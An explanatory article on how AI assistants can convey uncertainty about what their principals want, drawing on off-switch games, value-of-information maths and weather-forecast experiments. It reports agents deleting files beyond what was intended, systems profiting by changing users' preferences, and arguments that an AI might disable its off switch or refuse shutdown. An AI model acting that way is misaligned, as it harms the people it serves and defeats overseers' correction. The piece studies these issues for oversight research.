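# Communicating an AI system's uncertainty about what its principal wants

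## What an AI system can be unsure about when it is unsure what you want

An AI system that acts for someone works from an estimate of what that person wants, and the estimate is often unreliable. People give short instructions, leave out what seems obvious to them, and change their minds. Some haven't yet decided what they want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often see the system's doubt as useful, because a system that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to accept correction. But the person has to know about the doubt before they can correct the system.

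Economists call the party on whose behalf someone else acts the *principal*, such as an employer whose profit an employee is supposed to look after. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the term to machines. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) draws the same parallel, with the human as the company and the robot as the employee. The parallel is loose in one respect, because an employee has desires of their own. The robot in the game has none, so everything that goes wrong comes from what it doesn't know.

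The human knows the *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the principal wants them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a simple example about office supplies, in which the score is θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples), where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the human prefers paperclips. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.8, those choices score 72, 18 and 50, and the robot should make paperclips. If θ is 0.5, they score 45, 45 and 50, and it should make 50 of each. The robot cannot see θ and has only a *belief*, the probabilities it gives to the different things the principal might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and the robot can do as well as possible together even if the robot's choices depend only on the current situation and this belief. In that idealised game,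 anyone who could read the belief would know everything about the human's wishes that the robot needs.

The *overseer* is whoever checks the system and can correct it, and is often but not always the principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, lists three types of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. The businesses often do not follow conversations as they happen. A travel firm may have to answer for what its assistant did to a customer's booking even though no one at the firm saw the request, and its staff will know that the assistant had doubts only if the assistant recorded them.

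### Doubt about facts and doubt about wishes

SC Media UK's September 2026 news item *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a mistake about facts. A coding agent was rebuilding a test environment as part of a software repair. The folder it was working in contained junctions, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. The agent mistook them for ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was unsure what the owner wanted.

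*Preference uncertainty* is uncertainty about what the principal wants, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents (text-generating systems with access to software tools) know when to hold back. Some of the test instructions used verbs with several practical meanings. To "clear" could mean to archive, delete, publish or resolve; to "finalize" could mean to save a document or to send it. In the five such cases that the researchers examined by hand, no model pointed out the ambiguity. Some did no harm because they happened to pick the milder reading, which Liu and colleagues call "safety-by-luck". In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 wiped a usage history without first settling what "clear each one up" meant. The agents could see the files and messages but did not know which meaning was intended.

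The remedies differ accordingly. The coding agent could have settled its question without troubling anyone, by listing the contents of a folder or reading the manual on junctions. Neither inspecting a folder nor more training would settle what its owner meant by "clear". Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the person left out, so even a model that had memorised every release date would not know which country they had in mind. They cite a finding that ambiguities of this kind affect 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries.

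A single confidence score doesn't show whether a system is unsure which action to take or unsure what the user is asking for. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of the request "find me a shirt". An agent may have low confidence because the shop stocks hundreds of similar shirts, in which case it should go carefully, or because the buyer never gave a colour or size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev had agents report two scores, one for the action and one for the completeness of the request, and tested them on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. Averaged across five models, using two scores raised a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise by 73% over the single score.

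Real requests usually involve both kinds of doubt. If someone asks for "old" projects, an AI system may be unsure whether a project ended in March, which is a matter of fact, and whether ending in March makes it "old", which is up to the person who used the word.

### Where preference uncertainty comes from

Several quite different situations can lead an assistant to give even odds to two things its principal might want. These situations call for different behaviour, as An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out for home assistants in *Vision*.

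The instruction itself may be unclear. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) separates ambiguity, a property of language, from underspecification, a lack of context. The word "clear" is ambiguous in any office, whereas "Send it to Sam" is underspecified only if more than one person there is called Sam. So the system should search the context first and, if that doesn't help, ask the person about the unclear word or missing detail, which they can usually settle in a few seconds. Noticing the problem is the difficult part. Liu and colleagues built their tasks in pairs, one version clear and the other with a single defect, and gave credit only to an agent that acted on the clear version and held back on the defective one. Random choice would earn at most 25%. On ambiguous verbs, the best of 17 models, none newer than May 2026, scored 53.3%, and the model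 with the best overall score got 33.3%.

An assistant can understand a new user's request without knowing the user's preferences. It knows what "book me a hotel" means, but not whether this traveller cares more about price or quiet. It can ask or watch a few choices, and it should expect its uncertainty to shrink as it does so. A question about the general preference ("do you usually pay more for a quiet room?") is more useful than one about tonight's booking, because the answer will also apply to later bookings.

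When a system knows little about what a person wants, it usually relies on what other people wanted. This can be harder to spot than plain ignorance because the resulting belief may look confident. If nine in ten earlier customers chose the cheap hotel, an assistant may be 90% sure about a traveller it has never dealt with. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, measured how well one person's taste predicts another's. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of computer-generated app screens. On average, two of them picked the same screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was higher for forms (72%) and little better than chance for camera screens and login pages. A system can reasonably start with a guess based on other people, but it should let this person's own choices override the guess quickly and should not present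 it as knowledge of them. Peng and colleagues do roughly that. They model a newcomer as a weighted blend of earlier users and adjust the weights after eight comparisons, which take two or three minutes.

An assistant can also be unsure because the person has no preference. If a traveller has taken the aisle seat once and the window seat once, the assistant will give each even odds, and it will do the same if the traveller has taken each a hundred times. It should learn more about the first traveller. For the second, it should pick whichever seat is cheaper or easier to change without asking, because another question would only annoy. But the second traveller may be choosing by something the assistant can't see, such as a sore knee, and then one question about reasons may be worth asking. Indifference may explain some of the disagreement that Peng and colleagues found. Their scale had no neutral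 option, so participants with no preference between two screens had to choose anyway, and about three-quarters of all judgments were for "better" rather than "much better".

Researchers who study uncertainty usually divide it into a part that more data would reduce and a part that it would not. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division breaks down once a system can hold a conversation, because asking one question may resolve uncertainty that nothing in the original message could. The indifferent traveller suggests that a version of the division still applies, based on whether the person has an answer to give.

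What people want can also change. In the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward function stays fixed, so the system's belief can only get closer to it or further away. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both requests are clear, but the assistant has no reason to obey one Alice over the other. Asking her doesn't straightforwardly help, because the later Alice is the one who answers. A system that scores itself by what people want at each moment can also gain by changing what they want. In another example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 but, once converted, rates it at +100 each time, so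 converting him gives the system a positive total score after more than two rounds. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive wishes should count. Each one either rewarded this sort of influence or was so cautious that the system did nothing in many settings.

Most changes in what people want are more ordinary than Alice's and easier to handle. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests in records of real online behaviour. People kept returning to the same thing in 77% of them, and the interest faded in 13%. A sensible system dates its evidence, gives older evidence less weight, and checks again after a break in the pattern. Models do this imperfectly. The best set-up tested, GPT-5.5 with written notes about the user, still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests a harder case, in which an event in someone's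 life implies a new preference that they haven't yet mentioned.

Finally, the system may have several principals who want different things. If one business partner wants the files kept and the other wants them deleted, the assistant may know both wishes exactly, so reporting a 50% chance that the files should be kept would misdescribe its situation. More evidence about either partner won't help. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply here too. These theorems show that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would like. They also warn that principals may act strategically, since a partner who expects the assistant to compromise has a reason to exaggerate. So the assistant should raise the disagreement with the partners, or follow a rule they accepted beforehand. Askell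 and colleagues offer a partial rule of this kind, which gives Anthropic, the businesses and the users different degrees of trust, though they say the order is not strict.

### Calibration, discrimination and entropy

Researchers check the accuracy of a system's beliefs, whatever their source, in more than one way. One is *calibration*, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of its reading of each of ten instructions and 60% sure of its reading of each of another ten. If seven of the first ten readings and six of the second ten are right, the assistant is overconfident by 20 points at 90% and well calibrated at 60%. The average gap over all twenty is 10 points. Matsnev uses this average, called the expected calibration error.

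*Discrimination* is how well a signal separates right cases from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. If three right readings have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right reading has the higher confidence in five of the six right–wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

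An assistant can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so the overseer can't use the numbers to decide which cases to check. If it says "99%" whenever it is right and "95%" whenever it is wrong, its AUROC is 1, but an overseer who believes the numbers won't check any cases.

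*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is, regardless of whether the belief is right. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 bits for certainty, 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two wishes, 1 for an even split between two, and 1.58 for an even split among three.

### The old project files

In an invented example, the owner of some project files, who is both principal and overseer, tells an assistant, "Clear out the old project files by Friday." The assistant assigns a probability of 0.60 to the owner wanting the files archived, 0.30 to wanting only the drafts deleted, and 0.10 to wanting everything deleted. The table shows how many minutes of the owner's time each action would take under each wish.

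| What the assistant does | Owner wants files archived (0.60) | Owner wants only drafts deleted (0.30) | Owner wants everything deleted (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives the files | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Deletes the drafts | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Deletes everything | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Asks first | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each column is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the probabilities along the top are the system's belief. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs in its row, each weighted by the probability of its column. Most mistakes here are a nuisance, but the cost of deleting everything when the owner wanted something else is more than eight hours.

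The entropy of this belief is about 1.30 bits. If the 0.60 and the 0.10 were swapped, the assistant would think the owner most likely wants everything deleted. The entropy would still be 1.30 bits, but acting on the most likely reading would be far more dangerous. The probabilities also don't show what evidence they are based on. The assistant could have arrived at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by watching this owner tidy up ten times before, or by watching ten strangers tidy up once each, and knowing which would greatly change how much the owner trusted the figures.

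The owner has seen none of this and has a busy week. How should the assistant tell the owner what it believes? It could give a percentage or use a stock phrase such as "probably". It could also show what the folder would look like under each reading, point to the words "clear out" as the unclear part, or ask the owner what they meant.

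## What the overseer gains from being told

The assistant with the project files can archive them, delete the drafts, delete everything, or ask the owner. It believes the owner wants the files archived with probability 0.60, the drafts deleted with probability 0.30, and everything deleted with probability 0.10. Archiving would therefore lose the owner an expected 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 15 = 4.5 minutes. Deleting the drafts would lose 0.60 × 20 + 0.10 × 15 = 13.5 minutes, and deleting everything would lose 0.90 × 500 = 450 minutes. Asking takes 3 minutes of the owner's time whatever the owner wants, so the assistant should ask.

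With a belief of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the expected loss from archiving is only 2.25 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking. The assistant should therefore archive the files without asking, even though there is a one in five chance that the owner wanted something else.

Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the owner wants everything deleted. Deleting everything still has an expected loss of 0.10 × 500 = 50 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If it can't reach the owner, it should archive the files, at a loss of about 14 minutes, even though it is 90% sure that the owner wants them deleted. Deleting has a smaller expected loss than asking only when 500 × (1 − p) is below 3, where p is the probability that the owner wants everything deleted. This requires p to be above 99.4%. If a backup cut the loss from a wrong deletion to 20 minutes, p would only have to be above 85%.

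An overseer who hears only "I'm 90% sure" can't tell whether to step in, because that also depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be. In one case 80% confidence is enough to act on, and in another 99% is too little.

### The value of an answer

The question about the files is worth asking because the answer may change what the assistant does. *Value of information* is how much better one expects to decide after learning something than before. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), who train a model to ask by this standard in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for a question. In slightly simpler notation it is

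V = Σ P(answer) × max E[U | answer] − max E[U]

Here U is how much the person values the outcome, E is an average weighted by the assistant's belief, and "max" means the assistant picks the action with the highest average. The sum is the best expected result once the assistant has heard the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The last term is the best it can expect without asking. V is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer, but it can be too small to justify asking.

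If the owner says exactly what they want, the assistant can do it without losing any more time, so V is 4.5 minutes. The question takes 3 minutes, so the net gain is 1.5 minutes.

Questions about the same request can differ a lot in value. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more.

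In the project files example, suppose the assistant can ask only one yes-or-no question. "Should I keep the drafts?" is twice as valuable as "Do you want everything deleted?", even though wrongly deleting everything would be the worst mistake. If the assistant asks about deleting everything and the owner says "no", it archives the files, as it would have done without asking. The answer helps only in the one case in ten where the owner says "yes", when it saves 15 minutes, so V is 1.5. If the assistant asks about the drafts instead, it archives the files after a "yes", with no loss, and deletes the drafts after a "no", with an expected loss of 3.75 minutes. The average loss falls from 4.5 minutes to 1.5, so V is 3.

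Entropy cannot replace this calculation. Swapping the 0.60 and the 0.10 leaves the entropy unchanged, but the best action without asking then loses 11 minutes on average, so a full answer saves 11 minutes instead of 4.5.

### Why doubt gives a system a reason to wait

An overseer needs a system that not only asks good questions but also lets itself be stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U but the robot doesn't.

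Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that U is +10 and a 10% chance that it is −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who makes no mistakes will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which is worth 9. Waiting therefore gains 5. In general the gain is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad, and it is zero when the robot is certain of the action's utility, U. This is another case of the value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

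The result is less secure when the human makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the human in the numerical example gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 36%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, waiting beats acting only if the human errs less than about 5% of the time. The surer the robot is, the less human error it takes to make ignoring the human look better. Doubt is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes, but it may not be sufficient.

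An overseer's error rate depends partly on how clearly the system conveys its doubt. A confusing message leads to more wrong decisions, and the more often the overseer is wrong, the less reason the system has to wait for their decision.

In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Doubt beyond what the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and this loss grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

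The argument has critics. In the game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision, and *The Off-Switch Game* notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a version of this objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk. A system that learns about human wishes by a slightly wrong rule could refuse to be shut down, finish learning, and act on a mistaken conclusion it no longer doubts. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that the system would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in that paper.

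It matters a great deal whether the system's doubt covers the ways it might be wrong. The assistant with the project files considers three meanings of "clear out". If the owner meant a fourth, such as moving the files to another drive, more evidence could make the assistant certain of a wrong answer. Neth (2025) makes the related point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a system may not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences, and adds that it may not value learning in the first place.

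### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but an overseer usually doesn't. The assistant has just read the project files, and the owner may not have opened them for months. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when each side has private information.

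The paper's main example, the File Deletion Game, is also about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. An assistant writes code to delete the files, and only the assistant knows whether it has written legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. Both kinds of code are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to the pair. Not running it is worth 0.

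| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval and says nothing about the code. A human on version 1.0 would get an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 by agreeing, so they refuse and get 0. A human on version 2.0 would get an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

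The pair can do better without sending any messages. The assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for approval only when the code is modern. A human who knows this plan can infer from any request that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four cases are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no plan without messages does better. But the assistant now runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the human would have stopped if they had known the code was legacy.

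If the assistant can say which code it has written, it can always wait, and the human can agree in exactly the two good cases. The average is then (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, one point more than if the assistant waits silently. Telling the human also removes the assistant's reason to act without permission.

In the silent plan, a request for approval works as a message only if the human understands it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which the human doesn't. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A hazardous grab is worth −840 to the operator and a safe one +430, so the operator values the grab at +49 on average and would approve it if asked. The robot expects this,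 and asking carries a 100-point penalty, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. If both understood a request to mean "I have found a hazard", the operator would stop the grab. Tong puts the average gain from this understanding at 96 points, after allowing for the penalty and the robot's doubt about the operator's priorities. A robot that asked before every grab would lose this benefit, because a request would then leave the operator's estimate at 30%.

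Garber and colleagues prove that adding messages never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, because the two sides can ignore the extra messages and do what they did before. But the better plan may involve less waiting. The longer 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example with three situations the assistant can be in. In two of them, a wrong go-ahead loses many points, and whether to act depends on what the human knows. In the third, acting is fairly safe. With no messages, the assistant does best by waiting in all three, and the expected payoff is 7.5 points. With two messages, the assistant can use both to tell the human which of the risky situations it is in, and act without waiting in the third. This raises the expected payoff to 9.75. The two risky situations can be as rare as one likes, so the assistant may go from always waiting to almost never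 waiting. With three messages, it can report which of the three situations it is in and always wait again, which raises the expected payoff to 10.25.

With the published numbers, an assistant that always waits can also reach 9.75 by using one message for two of the situations. Raising one of the twelve payoffs by half breaks the tie, so the conclusion holds. Garber and colleagues found something similar when the human learns more. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, telling the human the full version number instead of just the first digit raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then no longer waits when it has one of the two kinds of code.

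A phrase such as "I'm not sure this is the one you meant" can convey very little, because the assistant can only include it or leave it out. An overseer who wants to approve every deletion should make approval a rule rather than rely on better messages to bring it about.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that both sides want the same thing, know the rules of the game and follow the best joint plan. They also assume a single round, a rational human, and messages and approvals that take no time or effort. The last assumption already fails for the owner of the project files, since every question takes three minutes. A real person also can't always ignore an extra message, which takes time to read and may mislead. Garber and colleagues also examine a human who draws no conclusion from the assistant's choice to wait, and giving that human more information can lower the payoff.

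### How to judge a display

A display is whatever the system shows the overseer, such as a percentage, a sentence or a picture. The theory explains why a good display would be valuable, but experiments are needed to find out which displays are good.

The simplest gain is that the overseer understands how uncertain the system is. An experimenter can test this by showing people a display and checking whether they take 60% to mean 60%, or can say which action the system rates as most likely to be wanted. People are unlikely to benefit from a display they misread, but they may still decide badly after reading it correctly.

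Decision quality therefore needs its own measure. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares people with an ideal user of the same display, who knows how often each situation arises and always makes the best choice. Its example is whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, and failing to salt on a night that freezes loses 100. Salting is the better choice when the chance of frost is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, which Wu and colleagues round to 10%. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of frost is equally likely to be 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%.

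Someone who ignores the forecast does best by never salting, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. With a display that shows the uncertainty, an ideal user salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69, so the display can save at most 2.27 points. A real user who loses 6.5 saves 1.46 points, or 64% of that maximum. A display that shows only the expected temperature saves nothing here, however clearly people read it, because the expected temperature is the same every night.

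A display's results can look better than they are when a study leaves out the score of someone who ignores the display. In an experiment on bus arrival times, researchers reported that half of the decisions people made with one display earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that an ideal player who never looked at any display would earn between 90% and 96% of that payoff, depending on the scenario.

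Wu and colleagues also divide the shortfall into belief loss and optimization loss. Belief loss comes from learning nothing from the display, as when someone takes every night to have an 8% chance of frost. Optimization loss comes from using information badly, as when someone who takes a 5% chance for 20% and a 16% chance for 40% can tell the nights apart but salts on both. A clearer display might help the first person, while the second needs help with the decision. In the bus experiment, people could mostly tell the forecasts apart, and much of the loss came from how they used them.

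Showing the expected gain or loss from each option can help with the decision. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025) reports an experiment in which people competed with a computer to sell an item, with the lowest bid winning. One display showed the chance of winning at each bid, from which bidders could work out the best bid themselves. Two others showed the expected profit for sellers with a range of costs. People bid better with the profit displays, but every group still bid too low, apparently because many people preferred a sure sale. Training improved their bids when outcomes were certain, but the improvement disappeared when outcomes depended on chance again. For the project files, this suggests showing "archiving: about 4.5 minutes, asking: 3 minutes" instead of "60%". However, sellers know their own costs, whereas the assistant's figures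 in minutes are themselves guesses about the owner.

A display should also help the overseer tell right cases from wrong ones. Suppose that 80 of an assistant's 100 plans match what the owner wants. An overseer who approves everything makes 80 correct decisions but catches no mistakes. Another, who approves 70 of the good plans and 10 of the bad ones, also makes 80 correct decisions but catches half of the mistakes. The difference shows up in AUROC, which is 0.5 for the first overseer and about 0.69 for the second. If each bad plan would delete everything, the second overseer is far more useful, despite stopping ten good plans.

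Finally, reading a display takes effort. Suppose an office manager approves the assistant's plans without knowing what each owner wants, but can phone the owner, which takes 3 minutes. In half of the jobs the assistant's belief is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and in the other half it is 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Without a display, the manager should always phone. If a display shows the belief, an ideal manager phones only about the first kind of job and lets the assistant archive in the second, which reduces the average loss to 2.625 minutes. The display saves about 22 seconds per job, so a manager who needs 30 seconds to read it would do better to ignore it. The saving would be far larger if some of the plans involved deleting everything.

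People under time pressure look for ways to avoid the effort of checking an AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Asking people which display they like won't reveal these shortcuts, since users also prefer and trust models that flatter them. An experimenter has to record how long people spend on a display and whether they still read it after the fiftieth plan.

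## The case for stating a number

The assistant with the project files could state its belief as 60% for archiving, 30% for deleting only the drafts, and 10% for deleting everything. American weather forecasts have likewise given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1965. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, has run a series of experiments with colleagues on how ordinary people use such figures.

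Advocates of stating a number mainly argue that people who face the same risk can have different things to lose. Suppose two office managers are each deciding whether to let the assistant archive someone else's files. Given the belief above, archiving loses 4.5 minutes on average. A manager who can reach the owner with a three-minute call should make it, while one who would need twelve minutes to track the owner down should let the assistant go ahead. If the assistant only says "check with the owner first", it gives the second manager bad advice. If it states the probabilities, each manager can weigh them against losses and delays that the assistant may know nothing about.

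LeClerc (2014) applies the argument to storms in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that Joslyn supervised. An evacuation order assumes a level of acceptable risk that residents may not share. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents ignored mandatory orders that warned of "certain death". They may have had other reasons for staying, so the figure doesn't show that a probability would have persuaded them to leave.

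Psychologists have often found that people reason badly about probability. Joslyn and LeClerc argue in *Decisions With Uncertainty* (2013) that this earlier work compared people with a perfect reasoner. Someone choosing a forecast format needs to know whether people decide better with a stated probability than without one.

### Salting the roads

Joslyn and LeClerc made that comparison with a computer game and published the results in 2012. LeClerc's dissertation reports them in detail. Psychology students each ran a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice, and those who played well won a few real dollars. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they saw a forecast low temperature, rated how much they trusted it, and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing on a mild night and $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. A player who wants to keep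 the most money should therefore salt whenever the chance of frost is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

The first experiment compared four formats, using data from 284 students. Some saw only the temperature. Others also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The rest saw the temperature and a computer's recommendation, which always followed the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average on half the nights, and by twice as much on the other half. The table gives the results for the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is how much more a student's choices would lose, on average, than those of someone who always followed the rule.

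| What students saw | Extra cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted needlessly (chance of frost 10–16%) | Failed to salt (chance of frost 17–23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Either kind of number cut the extra cost by about a third. The recommendation made no significant difference, although following it would have cut the extra cost to zero. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the computer arrived at its advice, and to others why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved the average value of their decisions or their trust. The rule is to salt on most nights, and on most of those nights the roads don't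 freeze. The students typically followed the advice for about three nights before giving up on it.

The last column of the table is evidence against stating a number. Just above the threshold, students who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted more often than students who saw no number. Apparently they thought a 20% chance of frost was too small to justify paying for salt. Of the 155 students across the experiment who saw the chance of frost in either form, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The few who named a percentage as their cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice what it should have been. Wu and colleagues would call this an optimization loss, because the students could tell riskier nights from safer ones but chose the wrong cut-off for salting.

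One possible remedy is to add the recommendation to the number, which LeClerc tested in a third experiment. Students who saw both made better decisions than students who saw only the temperature, but they failed to salt in the 17–23% range about as often. LeClerc favours the combination in the dissertation, but *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier summary of the experiments, reports no improvement over the number alone.

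Doubling the forecast error made everyone's decisions worse, but less so for students given numbers. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right decision under both the better and the worse forecasts. Students given numbers salted on 64% of those nights when forecasts were good and 72% when they were poor. They were right to salt more often, because a less reliable forecast of 34°F carries a higher chance of frost. Students without numbers salted less often when forecasts were poor, dropping from 63% to 58%.

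Trust fell in every group when the forecasts got worse. Students with numbers trusted the forecasts more overall, but their trust did not fall significantly less, so LeClerc overstates the result in describing the numbers as a kind of insulation against distrust. The 134 students who saw the poor forecasts first got no significant benefit from numbers, in decisions or in trust. They still distrusted the forecasts after these improved, rating their trust in the good ones at 2.36 on average, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen the good ones first. If an AI system guesses badly in its first week with a new user, stating percentages may do little to improve that user's trust or decisions afterwards.

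### False alarms

Perhaps the students ignored the computer because it gave too many false alarms. A forecaster could respond by warning less often, and LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared that approach with stating the chance of frost. They analysed data from 354 students who played a 60-night version of the game. The penalty was now $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of frost. The computer's threshold for recommending salt was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students who got recommendations also saw the chance of frost.

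Raising the cut-off from 10% to 40% reduced the number of nights with a recommendation from 56 to 15. The share of recommendations that were false alarms fell only from 68% to 53%, while the number of freezing nights without a recommendation rose from 0 to 11.

The researchers measured compliance relative to students who saw no advice, because people sometimes choose the action a computer would recommend anyway. A score of 1 means the advice had no effect.

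| Computer recommends salt at | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and number | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students complied most with the two middle cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30%, as a forecaster worried about false alarms might, had no significant effect on compliance, trust or decisions. Adding the number at the 20% cut-off raised compliance and saved students $59 a night, nearly half the gap between their losses and the $920 a perfect player would lose.

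The bottom row matters more for oversight. In that row, the computer's advice was poor, and anyone who followed it would have lost about $1,138 a night. Students did better by ignoring it, and better still when they could see the chance of frost. So seeing the number made people more willing to accept good advice without making them follow bad advice. An overseer needs the number to have the same effect when an AI system may have misjudged how bad a mistake would be. However, more than half of the warnings were false alarms in every group, so the experiment can't show how people treat a system that is rarely wrong.

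### Who benefits less

Students at a selective university may be unusually comfortable with percentages. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) ran the salting game online with the wider public and also tested people's numeracy. In the largest of three experiments, with 695 people, those who saw only the temperature lost an average of $1,053 a night, while those who saw the chance of frost lost $1,020.

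Numbers did not significantly help the least numerate quarter of participants in any of the experiments, but didn't harm them either. Klockow-McClain (2019), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Lower-Numeracy Populations*, argues for a design standard that takes such people into account, because they already fare worse in areas such as personal finance. More numerate participants also made better decisions in some groups that saw no probability. Some of their advantage must therefore come from being better at weighing the cost of salt against the penalty, which a clearer percentage won't help with.

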